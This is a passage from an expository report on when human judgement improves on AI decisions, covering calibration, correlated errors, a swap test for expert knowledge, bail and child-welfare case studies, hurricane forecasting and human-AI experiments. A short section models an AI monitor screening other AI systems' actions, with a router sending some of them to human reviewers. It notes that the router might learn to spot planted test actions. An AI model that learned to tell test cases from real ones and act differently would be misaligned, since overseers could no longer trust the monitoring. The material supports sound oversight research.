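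The person must be truly certain, because even calibrated confidence of 0.95 may not be enough. Suppose a person reports 0.95 on 200 cases and is right on 190 of them, as calibration requires. If the AI disagrees on 15 of the 200, all ten of the person's errors may be among those 15, and overriding the AI would then be right five times and wrong ten times. People are also less reliable when they feel sure than the exception requires, as the overconfident participants in Bowman and colleagues' study showed.

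The theorem covers only what can be guaranteed, so experiments are needed to show whether relying on confidence works well on a particular task. It also depends on scoring by the number of right answers. If the score is instead the squared error of a probability, averaging the judges' probabilities is reliable. Peng and colleagues leave open what happens with more than two possible answers.

### Independent errors

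Knowing that the parties' errors are independent, or knowing how their judgements relate to each other and to the truth, can make up for what calibration lacks. Independence makes the arithmetic simple. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of the cases and each raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy patients. An alarm from either, taken by itself, means only a 6.5% chance of disease. If their errors are independent, alarms from both mean an 83% chance, which may justify treatment when neither alarm would alone. But if the doctor also raised a false alarm for half of the healthy patients the AI wrongly flagged, alarms from both would mean only about a 9% chance.

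Independent errors are less useful when the two parties disagree and nothing indicates how sure each one is. If an AI is right 85% of the time and a person 70%, and their errors are independent, the AI is right in 71% of their disagreements, so the best policy is to follow it every time. The person can improve on the AI only if confidence varies from case to case, so that a sure person can outweigh an unsure AI.

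Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out how much correlation such a combination can tolerate. A two-answer version of their model shows the idea. The AI and the person each receive a noisy signal of the truth, of strength $a_A$ and $a_H$, and a party with strength $a$ is right with probability $\Phi(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the noise in the two signals has correlation $\rho$, the best possible combination has strength $r$, where

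$$r^2 = a_A^2 + \frac{(a_H - \rho\, a_A)^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

The last term is the person's contribution. It is never negative, but it vanishes when $\rho = a_H/a_A$. An AI that is right 85% of the time has strength 1.04, and a person who is right 70% of the time has strength 0.52, so the person contributes nothing when the correlation is about 0.5:

| Correlation of the noise | Accuracy of the best combination |
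|---|---|
| 0 | 87.7% |
| 0.2 | 86.1% |
| 0.4 | 85.2% |
| 0.51 | 85.0% |

Above this correlation the gain returns, but the combination moves away from the person's answer, because the person's signal is now mainly useful for cancelling noise that it shares with the AI's. Few people would describe this as human judgement adding value. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) uses a different framework and proves that above a critical correlation of errors, no way of combining the two parties achieves complementarity.

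Steyvers and colleagues had 145 people and five image classifiers label 4,800 distorted pictures. They estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a machine, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. They counted a person and a machine as complementary if together they beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines. This happened only in a fairly narrow band where people and machines were about equally accurate. Within that band, a person could be a better partner for a machine than a second machine that was more accurate than the person. Under their model, uncorrelated errors would widen the band, but it would still have limits.

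Those classifiers are old, but Shi and colleagues found something similar with recent language models on safety tasks. They measured correlation differently, by whether each party's answer was right or wrong. The correlation was 0.41 between people and models, and 0.60 between two models from different companies. In the example of the 1,000 cases, a correlation of 0.41 would reduce the opportunity from 6% to 3.8%. People seem to make different mistakes from AIs, but their errors are far from independent.

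It gets harder still when nobody is sure how good one of the parties is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a person who knows their own accuracy but not the AI's. The person wants a way of using the AI's forecasts that is guaranteed to improve on ignoring them. Let $\delta$ be the least that the AI's forecasts could covary with the truth, $\gamma$ the most that the two parties' errors could covary, and $\nu$ the share of the variance in the person's own signal that is noise. The guarantee is possible only if

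$$\gamma < \delta\,\nu.$$

Uncorrelated or negatively correlated errors satisfy this condition as long as the AI's forecasts are known to contain some information. Positively correlated errors satisfy it only if the person's forecasts are noisy enough or the AI's are good enough.

Byun and Wilder's baseline is the person alone, so their result doesn't directly cover improving on a better AI. But the same algebra applies with the roles exchanged, when the AI's accuracy is well measured and the person's is uncertain. The noise share is then the fraction of the variance in the AI's signal that is noise, and it shrinks as the AI improves. If it is 10%, consulting the person guarantees a gain only if the covariance of the errors is less than a tenth of the person's guaranteed covariance with the truth. With a smaller noise share, less shared error is enough to rule out that guarantee.

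Byun and Wilder compared people's forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that the errors had a correlation of 0.96 on questions about future events and 0.22 on the results of 43 social science experiments. The 0.96 partly reflects chance in the events. If two forecasters both say 70% and the event doesn't happen, both miss by 70 points, however differently they reasoned. Telling the model to take a contrarian view lowered the correlation to 0.50 for the events and −0.34 for the experiments, but no other combination of prompt and task, out of 12, turned a positive correlation negative. The contrarian prompt also made the model's forecasts of the experiments less accurate, and combining them with the human forecasts reduced the squared error by only about 6%. Byun and Wilder conclude that developers would have to train models to complement people, because prompting doesn't reliably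 make them do so.

### Regions of advantage

The alternative to independence is to learn where each party does better. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) divides the cases into regions where each party's expected loss is constant. In a hypothetical example, a doctor and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease. The doctor is off by 0.75 grades on average, and the algorithm by 0.50. There are two equally common types of patient, and the combined system gives the doctor a weight of 25% on type 1 and 75% on type 2.

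| | Doctor's loss | Algorithm's loss | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar strengths: type 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Similar strengths: type 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| **Average** | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Different strengths: type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Different strengths: type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| **Average** | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The averages and weights are the same in both versions, but the combination beats the algorithm only in the version where the doctor's and the algorithm's strengths differ more. In the other version, the doctor is still better on type 2, and an ideal router would reach 0.43 by sending those cases to the doctor. The 25% and 75% weights are too coarse to benefit from such a small advantage.

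The general condition follows in two steps. Let $w$ be the weight on the person in a region, $h$ and $a$ the two parties' losses there, and $\bar h$ and $\bar a$ their averages. The combined loss is $\bar a + E[w(h-a)]$, so the person helps if $E[w(a-h)]$ is positive. Splitting this expectation into a product of averages and a covariance gives

$$\operatorname{Cov}(w,\, a-h) > (\bar h - \bar a)\, E[w].$$

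The covariance on the left side measures how closely the person's influence follows the person's advantage. The right side grows with the AI's average lead and with how much the system relies on the person. Giving the person the same weight everywhere makes the covariance zero, so the combination can never beat the better of the two. Complementarity is also impossible if the AI is at least as good as the person in every region.

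The last point depends on Donahue and colleagues' assumption that the combined loss in each region lies between the two parties' losses. That holds for a router, which has to pick one of the answers. Pooling independent evidence can do better than both parties, which is why combining the two alarms helped even though neither party was better anywhere.

A person can improve on a better algorithm even when both do worse on the same type of case. In another of Donahue and colleagues' examples, type 1 is harder for both, with losses of 1.48 for the person and 0.53 for the algorithm, against 0.02 and 0.47 on type 2. The same weights again bring the combined loss down to 0.45, because the person is far better on type 2. A human role is therefore worth looking for where the person's lead is greatest, which may be on cases that are also relatively easy for the AI.

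### What changes as the AI improves

The opportunity is the AI's error rate multiplied by the person's accuracy on the AI's errors:

$$\Omega = \Pr(A=0)\,\Pr(H=1 \mid A=0) \le \Pr(A=0).$$

It can therefore never exceed the error rate. An AI that is right 99% of the time leaves at most one case in 100 for anyone to correct. Meanwhile the risk grows, because there are more right answers for the person to overturn. Suppose the person stays at 70% overall and 40% on the AI's errors, as in the 1,000 cases:

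| AI's accuracy | Opportunity | Risk | Risk divided by opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 6% | 21% | 3.5 |
| 95% | 2% | 27% | 13.5 |
| 99% | 0.4% | 29.4% | 73.5 |

The last column shows how many times more likely a router must be to select a case from the opportunity than a case from the risk if it is to improve on the AI alone. At 99%, the router has to be extremely selective, even though the person is as capable as before. The 40% may also change. It would fall if the remaining errors are ones that everyone finds hard, and rise if they are odd mistakes that anyone would notice. If people respond to better AI by giving it harder tasks, its error rate in use may not fall at all.

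A good enough AI can also do better alone than with a person who sees its answer before judging. Amin and colleagues model a person who treats the AI's advice as independent evidence, although both draw partly on the same facts, and so counts those facts twice. An ideal reasoner would allow for the overlap and always do better than the AI alone. A person who double-counts does better only until the AI's evidence becomes precise enough, and that threshold depends on how much of the AI's information they already had. One version of the model assumes that the person's own evidence is as precise as the prior knowledge everyone starts with. With a 10% overlap, the AI alone then does better than the pair once its evidence is about 5.7 times as precise as the person's. With a 45% overlap, the threshold falls to 1.5 times, and above 75% the pair is never the best option.

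Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually outperforms people using AI if the AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. In their model, this happens entirely because of how the person combines the evidence. That is a reason to collect the person's judgement separately and combine the evidence with a formula, if there is data to fit one.

### When a few corrections are worth a lot

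All of this counts every error equally. If some errors do far more harm than others, a person can be worth consulting even when doing so lowers accuracy. Suppose that the person can only stop things the AI has approved. Let $L_m$ be the loss when a harmful item gets through, $L_s$ the loss from stopping a harmless one, and $k$ the cost of a review. Asking the person about case $x$ is worthwhile if

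$$\Pr(\text{harmful and stopped} \mid x)\,L_m - \Pr(\text{harmless and stopped} \mid x)\,L_s > k.$$

In an invented example, an AI monitor approves 10,000 actions by other AI systems, ten of them harmful. A router sends 500 of the approved actions to a person, including six of the ten. The person stops three of the six but also stops 25 harmless actions by mistake, so the number of correct decisions falls by 22. But if each harmful action would have cost \$100,000, each mistaken stop costs \$500 and each review costs \$20, the person saves \$300,000 at a cost of \$22,500. The savings would equal the cost if each harmful action cost \$7,500.

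The bound on opportunity still applies, but it is measured in dollars. The AI's errors would have cost a total of \$1 million, so no supervisor could save more than that. Making the AI more accurate lowers this bound only insofar as it removes the expensive errors.

High stakes favour the person here because the person's mistakes cost little, whereas in the earlier calculation about comparative advantage they counted against the less accurate checker because a wrong verdict did great harm. This holds only if the person can block actions but not release ones the AI has blocked. If the person could also release them, a single mistake could cost \$100,000, and the savings could disappear quickly.

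It also depends on a router whose selection of a twentieth of the cases includes six of the ten harmful actions. This is hard to learn from experience, because a random sample of 10,000 approved actions contains about ten harmful ones, and the person would catch only some of those. Designers could plant harmful actions to get more data, but the router might then learn to recognise planted ones. Training data is often scarce for the cases where a person's correction would be most valuable.

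## What records of past decisions show about human knowledge

Hospitals, courts and welfare agencies already keep much of the data that a router needs. Their files often contain the facts an algorithm would use, the decision a person made, and what happened afterwards. These files can be used to compare the person's accuracy with the algorithm's, but a person who is less accurate can still have knowledge that the algorithm lacks.

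*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple model of how this happens. An outcome is the sum of two quantities, $X$ and $U$, plus noise. The algorithm has the exact value of $X$ but no information about $U$. The expert can tell only whether each is positive or negative. The algorithm can be far more accurate because its information about $X$ is exact, but only the expert has any information about $U$.

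### Swapping the experts' judgements

Suppose two patients look identical to the algorithm. A doctor admitted one and sent the other home, and only one of them turned out to need urgent treatment. If the doctor knew nothing beyond the algorithm's inputs, the patient who needed treatment was as likely to have been sent home as admitted. Over many such pairs, swapping the two decisions would help about as often as it hurt. If swapping would nearly always hurt, the doctors must have been using information the algorithm didn't have.

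Alur and colleagues turn this into a statistical test. The hypothesis they try to reject is that the expert's judgement $\hat Y$ carries no information about the outcome $Y$ once the inputs $X$ are known:

$$Y \perp \hat Y \mid X$$

The test has four steps:

1. Pair up cases whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the errors in the experts' actual judgements.
3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to exchange the two judgements, then count the errors again. Repeat this 1,000 times or so.
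4. Work out how often the shuffled judgements have fewer errors than the real ones, counting ties as half. This is the p-value, roughly the chance that experts with no private knowledge would have done so well.

The test doesn't require a model of how the experts think or a particular algorithm to compare them with. If it rejects the hypothesis, no algorithm trained only on those inputs can capture everything the experts know.

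Alur and colleagues applied it to 3,617 patients who came to three US hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Emergency doctors have to decide whether to admit such patients. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard aid, gives each patient a number from 0 to 23 based on nine facts: two blood measurements (urea nitrogen and haemoglobin), blood pressure, pulse, sex, and whether the patient has heart failure, has liver disease, has black stools, or fainted with the bleed. Guidelines say that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

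The researchers counted a patient as needing admission if they had an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back within 30 days. About 42% of patients met this definition. The table compares the doctors with simple rules that admit everyone above a given score.

| Rule | Accuracy | Admitted, among those who needed it | Admitted, among those who did not |
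|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 55% | 99% | 76% |
| Score above 0 | 53% | 99% | 81% |
| Score above 1 | 60% | 98% | 67% |
| Score above 2 | 66% | 97% | 57% |
| Score above 7 | 79% | 73% | 16% |

The doctors are less accurate than every rule except the most cautious one. Much of this gap is deliberate, since they would rather admit someone needlessly than send home a patient who is still bleeding.

The swap test gives a very different impression of the doctors. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, exchanging the decisions changed the number of errors in only 44. In the other pairs, the doctors had treated both patients the same way or both patients had the same outcome. Of the 44 exchanges, 42 increased the number of errors and two reduced it. If each exchange had been equally likely to do either, the chance of at least 42 increases would be less than one in ten billion. The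 doctors may have known, for example, whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but are not among the nine inputs.

The evidence that the doctors had private knowledge is strong, but that knowledge added only about 2 percentage points to their accuracy. Shuffling the decisions within those 1,000 pairs would add, on average, about 40 errors to the 2,000 decisions.

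Part of the result may have another explanation. If being in hospital makes an urgent procedure more likely, admissions will match outcomes even when the doctor had no special knowledge. Alur and colleagues reply that a separate specialist usually decides on the procedure. This reduces the problem but may not remove it, because the specialist mostly sees patients the emergency doctor has already admitted.

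Pairs that are not quite identical are weaker evidence, because a small difference in the inputs might be the reason the doctor treated the two patients differently. Using nearly all the patients gave 1,808 pairs, 265 of them imperfect, and the result was similar (66 exchanges added errors and four removed them). Alur and colleagues prove a limit on how much imperfect pairs can raise the rate of false positives, but the limit is loose. With 1,808 pairs, it allows an extra 84 percentage points if the odds in the worst-matched pair are 50.1 to 49.9 instead of even. The test therefore suits an algorithm with a few inputs much better than one that uses a whole medical record, where no two patients are the same.

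### Finding the groups where doctors help

The swap test doesn't identify which patients the doctors know something about, and a router needs that information. Groups of identical patients are far too small to judge the doctors on separately. Among 2,893 of the patients there were 669 such groups, with an average of about four people in each. Anyone testing all 669 at the usual 5% level should also expect about 33 false positives.

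Grouping patients by their score gives much larger groups. Within most of these groups, the doctors' decisions still tracked the outcomes, but a better algorithm might have used the same nine inputs to tell those patients apart. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) therefore look for groups in between. They choose a class of models, $\mathcal F$, that an organisation could realistically use, then divide the patients into groups within which none of those models can predict the outcome.

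Covariance makes this exact. Within a group, the covariance between a model's predictions and the outcome is positive if the model tends to give higher predictions to the patients who turn out to need treatment, and zero if its predictions have no linear relation to the outcome. A group $S$ is $\alpha$-indistinguishable if this covariance is no larger than some small number $\alpha$, in either direction, for every model in the class:

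$$|\operatorname{Cov}(f(X), Y \mid X \in S)| \le \alpha \quad \text{for all } f \in \mathcal F.$$

The next step is to calculate the covariance between the doctors' decisions and the outcome within the same group. If it is clearly different from zero, the doctors are telling apart patients who look alike to all the models. If it is zero, this method gives no reason to ask the doctors.

Alur and colleagues also prove how much asking is worth. Within each group, fit a straight line that predicts the outcome from the doctor's decision. Its mean squared error is lower than that of any model in the class by at least

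$$4\operatorname{Cov}(Y, \hat Y \mid X \in S)^2 - 2\alpha.$$

In an invented group, half the patients need treatment. The doctors send home only 10% of the group, and only one in ten of those needs treatment. The covariance is 0.04, so if $\alpha$ is negligible, the guaranteed improvement is 0.0064. The actual improvement is about 0.018, from an initial squared error of 0.25. These doctors are very good at choosing whom to send home, but they send home so few patients that their decisions provide little information about most of the group.

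In the emergency-room data, the class consisted of decision trees that use at most three questions about the nine inputs and the score. The method reduced the 669 groups to seven. Among 724 patients the researchers had set aside, the doctors' decisions still correlated with outcomes within groups, most clearly in the fourth. But across all the patients, adding the doctors' decisions lowered the mean squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, which was not a significant improvement.

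A hospital could still use the groups to decide when to ask a doctor. For each group it can admit everybody, discharge everybody or leave the decision to the doctor, which makes $3^7 = 2{,}187$ possible rules. Alur and colleagues describe two of them. One admits everyone in the highest-risk group and leaves the rest to the doctors. It automates 7.6% of decisions and gets exactly the doctors' results, because the doctors also admitted everyone in that group. The other leaves only the fourth group to the doctors and automates 86% of decisions. It admits 97.4% of the patients who need admission and 53.6% of those who don't, while the doctors admit 99.7% and 77.0%.

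For every 1,000 patients, the more automated rule would avoid about 136 unnecessary admissions but send home about ten more people who needed to stay. Alur and colleagues warn that this may be unacceptable, since guidelines call for such rules to catch at least 99% of the patients who need to stay. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the doctors. Admitting everyone with a score above 2, without asking a doctor, catches 97% of those patients and admits 57% of the others. The difference between 57% and 53.6% could easily be chance in a sample of this size. The researchers also compared all 2,187 rules on the same 724 patients, which tends to make the best-performing rules look better than they are.

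### Putting a value on the information

The decision to consult someone depends on how much their information would improve the result, and that depends on what is at stake. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, measure this by imagining an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how every signal relates to the outcome. Let $R(V)$ be the average payoff this decision-maker can get from seeing $V$. The value of the information that human decisions $D^H$ add to the AI's predictions $D^{AI}$ is then

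$$R(D^H, D^{AI}) - R(D^{AI}).$$

This can be zero even when there is an opportunity. Suppose the earlier 1,000 cases are yes/no questions, so the person and the AI disagree on 270 of them. If only the number of right answers matters, the ideal decision-maker still follows the AI every time, and the person's answers add nothing despite the 6% opportunity.

Suppose a thorough check is also available, which always finds the right answer and costs a fifth as much as an error. With only the AI's answers, every case has a 15% chance of being wrong, which is too low to justify a check, so the total cost is that of 150 errors. With the person's answers as well, the AI's answer has a 22% chance of being wrong when the two disagree. Checking those 270 cases costs as much as 54 errors, and 90 errors remain where both were wrong, for a total of 144. The option to check therefore makes the person's answers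 worth six errors, although the person is no more accurate than before.

With real records, nobody knows the ideal decision-maker's probabilities. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, estimate these probabilities by training two models to predict the outcome, one using only the AI's predictions and the other also using the human decisions. They find the best decision under each model for every case and average the difference in payoff. They recommend cross-validation because a model with more inputs can otherwise look better by fitting noise.

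One study tested whether radiologists and AI models add to each other's information about chest X-rays, using blood tests for signs of heart trouble as the correct answer. Radiologists' written reports added information to the predictions of all five image models tested, and every model added information to the reports. But using the radiologists' information would require a system that can interpret the reports, because the information is spread through the text rather than given as a single verdict.

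For videos that might be deepfakes, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information, and unaided people's judgements contained about 15%. When people saw the AI's prediction and could revise their judgement, their figure rose only to about 30%, less than half that of the prediction itself. This method measures what an ideal user could do with the information, which may be far more than real people manage.

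### Judges who overrule a risk score

Bail decisions provide a large test of how people use private information. In the United States, judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial often see an algorithm's risk score and recommendation, and can overrule the recommendation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges by law had to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest.

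A lenient judge releases more high-risk defendants and will see more misconduct, even if the judge is excellent at assessing risk. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had overruled it at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

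Those judges seem to have differed from the others in their use of facts the algorithm didn't have. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm to predict each group's decisions from the recorded facts alone. The better judges outperformed the one that imitated them, so whatever else they were using must have helped. The weaker judges did worse than their own imitation, which suggests that their extra information mostly added noise. The better judges would otherwise be hard to pick out, because both groups overruled the original algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The groups were also similar in age, politics and experience, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

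Some of that noise came from the weaker judges giving too much weight to things like an out-of-state address. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a violent crime while on release. In a survey, they put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges put more on mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford bail.

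A court with these results might do better to limit which judges can overrule the algorithm than to look for the cases that judges in general decide well. To choose those judges, the court would need a long record for each one and a way to deal with a serious gap in the data.

The algorithm would have released some defendants whom the judges detained. Because the judges detained them, the records contain no evidence of whether they would have misbehaved if released. The share of judges who do worse than the algorithm can be anything from 0% to 98%, depending on how many of the detained defendants one assumes would have misbehaved, from none to all.

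Angelova and colleagues fill the gap by relying on the court having assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose that three judges see similar defendants with low risk scores and release 70%, 80% and 90% of them, and that 10%, 12% and 14% of those released misbehave. Extending the line suggests that 16% would misbehave if a judge released them all, which is also the estimate for an algorithm that releases everyone with such a score. Repeating this at different risk-score cutoffs gives the misconduct rate the algorithm would have at each judge's release rate.

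The estimate depends on the line continuing as expected beyond the most lenient judge. The researchers got similar results with several ways of extending the line and different definitions of misconduct. Many other records lack random assignment. A company whose AI blocks suspicious transactions, for example, may never learn which were honest.

### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

People did much better at overruling a malfunctioning algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Screeners there answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them a risk score for each call, from 1 to 20, calculated from administrative records. It later discovered that a technical fault had fed the model some wrong inputs, so screeners sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case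 for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the screeners' decisions on 11,802 calls.

Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners sent almost 60% for investigation when the true score was higher than the one displayed, and about 30% otherwise. They seem to have been right to do so, because after investigation the agency opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range. For children whose true risk was high enough to make investigation the default, the chance of an investigation was about the same whatever score the screener saw.

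Screeners were worse at noticing scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of the calls that the system marked for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those it marked by mistake. Ignoring the mark required a supervisor's approval, which may partly explain the small difference. At lower scores, screeners showed little sign of correcting overestimates.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that screeners had heard the call and could look up the correct facts in the same administrative records. They had also learned the job before the score existed, and newer staff might not do as well. But some apparent corrections of the algorithm may just be screeners reaching their own conclusions and paying little attention to the score.

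This is good evidence for keeping people as a safeguard against faults. It is much weaker evidence that they could improve on a working algorithm, because the screeners were judged largely by how closely their decisions matched the score a working algorithm would have shown. Once the county fixed the fault, that part of their advantage would disappear. The bail judges were overruling a score that worked, and most of them made things worse.

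### Hurricane forecasters and Google DeepMind's model

Weather records avoid the problem of missing outcomes, because a forecast doesn't affect where a hurricane goes. The US National Hurricane Center issues an official forecast every six hours and later checks it against the storm's path and strength. Its forecasters see the computer models first, so the official forecast combines human and machine judgement. For years, it was about as good as the best models or averages of models.

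In 2025 the forecasters also began to use an AI model from Google DeepMind. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, give the average errors for that season's storm tracks, in nautical miles:

| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
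| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

The official forecast beat nearly every model, but DeepMind's was usually more accurate. Forecasters could have lowered their average error at most of these ranges by copying its forecasts. But at the start of the season nobody knew how the untried model would perform, and it wasn't available for the first few storms.

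The forecasters did better against the model on wind speed. In the eastern Pacific their errors were smaller than the model's at every range, and in the Atlantic the two were about even. They were also better than the available models at detecting rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day. One would hope for human judgement to help in such rare, dangerous cases. But Cangialosi and colleagues measured detection over three seasons, and DeepMind's model was available for only part of the last one, so most of the comparison is with older models.

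By 2026 the forecasters had a season's experience with the model, and it was still much better at predicting storm tracks. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that up to 6 September its track errors at five days were as much as 30% smaller than the official forecast's. On wind speed it was still only about as accurate as the official forecast. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October the model correctly predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models pointed towards Louisiana.

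A model's predicted track can jump back and forth from one run to the next, which is a problem for someone deciding whether to evacuate a city. Forecasters move the official track gradually, knowingly giving up some accuracy to keep it steady. Average error doesn't measure the benefit of that steadiness. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner and more steadily. This is a real contribution, although a formula for smoothing the model's output might achieve much of the same effect.

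The averages also don't show whether forecasters know anything the model doesn't. To find out, researchers would need something like the swap test. They would exchange the forecasters' adjustments within pairs of forecasts in which the model's output and the state of the storm were nearly the same, and see whether the errors grow. If they do, the forecasters have useful information but are giving it too much weight, and a formula that moved the model's track slightly towards theirs could be more accurate than either.

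### Knowledge that a better algorithm would absorb

Even a clear result from such a test applies only to the inputs and models tested. If the hospitals added blood thinners to the bleeding score, some of the patients who looked identical would no longer match, and the doctors' advantage might shrink. A more capable model can have the same effect without new inputs, since it may separate patients whom a tree with three questions groups together. Likewise, the radiologists had an advantage over five image models but might add nothing to a newer one.

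An algorithm can use some human knowledge and still need a person, for example to examine a patient or ask about blood thinners. The person's job then becomes collecting information, and the algorithm may be better at deciding what to do with it.

People who supervise AI often don't have private information of this sort. A reviewer who reads the same transcript as an AI judge can add something only by understanding it better or noticing something the AI missed. Records could still show whether reviewers do this. Alur and colleagues point out that their swap test can use an algorithm's own prediction as its only input. One could pair transcripts that the AI judge scored the same, swap the reviewers' verdicts within each pair, and count the errors against trustworthy answers. A better AI judge could later rescore the old transcripts, and the same human verdicts would show whether the reviewers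 still knew anything it had missed. They would not show how well reviewers would do on the harder transcripts that newer models produce.

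## Experiments on who should assign the work

A hospital's or court's records of past decisions can show that people know something an algorithm doesn't. But they show little about how another arrangement would have worked, because the hospital or court had already chosen who would decide each case. In an experiment, researchers can give the same task to a person, to an AI and to both together, and can vary which of them assigns the work.

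Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in Hedges' $g$, which expresses them in standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be compared. On average, people with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$), but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone ($g = -0.23$, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

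Pairs of a person and an AI did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task ($g = 0.46$). When the AI was better, the pairs did worse than the AI alone ($g = -0.54$).

One set of experiments shows the contrast clearly because each task used the same interface and participant pool, and the AI was equally accurate. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55% right, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people got 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Malone's explanation, in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, is that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. The figures fit this explanation. People could have scored 69% on the hotel reviews by following the AI on a random 78% of them and ignoring it on the rest, so their choices of when to follow it added nothing.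 On the birds, no random mixture could have reached 90%, because neither people nor the AI scored that high alone.

In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, the person saw the AI's input and then made the final decision. The meta-analysis is therefore mostly evidence about arrangements in which the person decides in each case whether to rely on the AI. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their pooled result was positive ($g = 0.22$), but it comes from four effect sizes and could easily be chance.

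AI has improved a great deal since 2023, and Recchia and colleagues point out that the meta-analysis found no overall effect among its studies from 2022–23. A newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), found no further improvement. It used AI agents to search for, read and extract data from experiments with generative AI, with checks on samples of the agents' work. As of October 2026, pairs did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone ($g = -0.35$, or −0.20 without outlying experiments). Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, but this comparison was exploratory, and those experiments may have differed in other ways. The agents found 1,955 comparisons with people alone and only 171 that also measured the AI alone, so most of this research can't show whether the person added anything.

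*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) is one exception to the average. In it, people working with GPT-4o, by now an old model, did better than GPT-4o alone. They also improved on questions the AI could not solve by itself, so they must have been doing more than copying its answers.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reply to the original meta-analysis that its experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Participants typically did one session of about 30 cases, without practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave this feedback in any condition. The average effect was $g = 0.12$ with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither estimate was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider where the AI also explained its answers (0.30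 with feedback and −0.31 without). It is reasonable to hypothesise that feedback helps, but none of the studies varied only the feedback. People supervising a superior AI would also rarely get such feedback.

### When the AI delegates to people

In *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) compared a human manager with an AI manager on the same task. They took 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and recruited 449 people through an online marketplace for small jobs. For each photograph, participants chose among ten categories, such as breeds of dog, and earned five cents for a right answer. The AI was GoogLeNet, an image classifier.

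Some participants worked alone. Others could press a button to hand an image to the AI, whose answer then counted as theirs. They knew the AI's overall accuracy but never saw its answers. In the remaining arrangement, the AI chose which images to hand to a person.

| Arrangement | Participants | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 149 | 71.7% |
| AI alone | none | 77.0% |
| People, who could delegate to the AI | 154 | 74.0% |
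| AI, which could delegate to people | 146 | 87.0% |

The AI, an image classifier, gave its chosen answer for each image a score between 0 and 1, and delegated the image to a person if the score was below 0.717. That threshold was the average accuracy of the people who worked alone, so the AI delegated an image when it seemed less likely to be right than a typical person on a typical image. The ideal rule would compare the AI and the person on the same image, but this cruder rule still beat the AI alone with all but three of the 146 participants.

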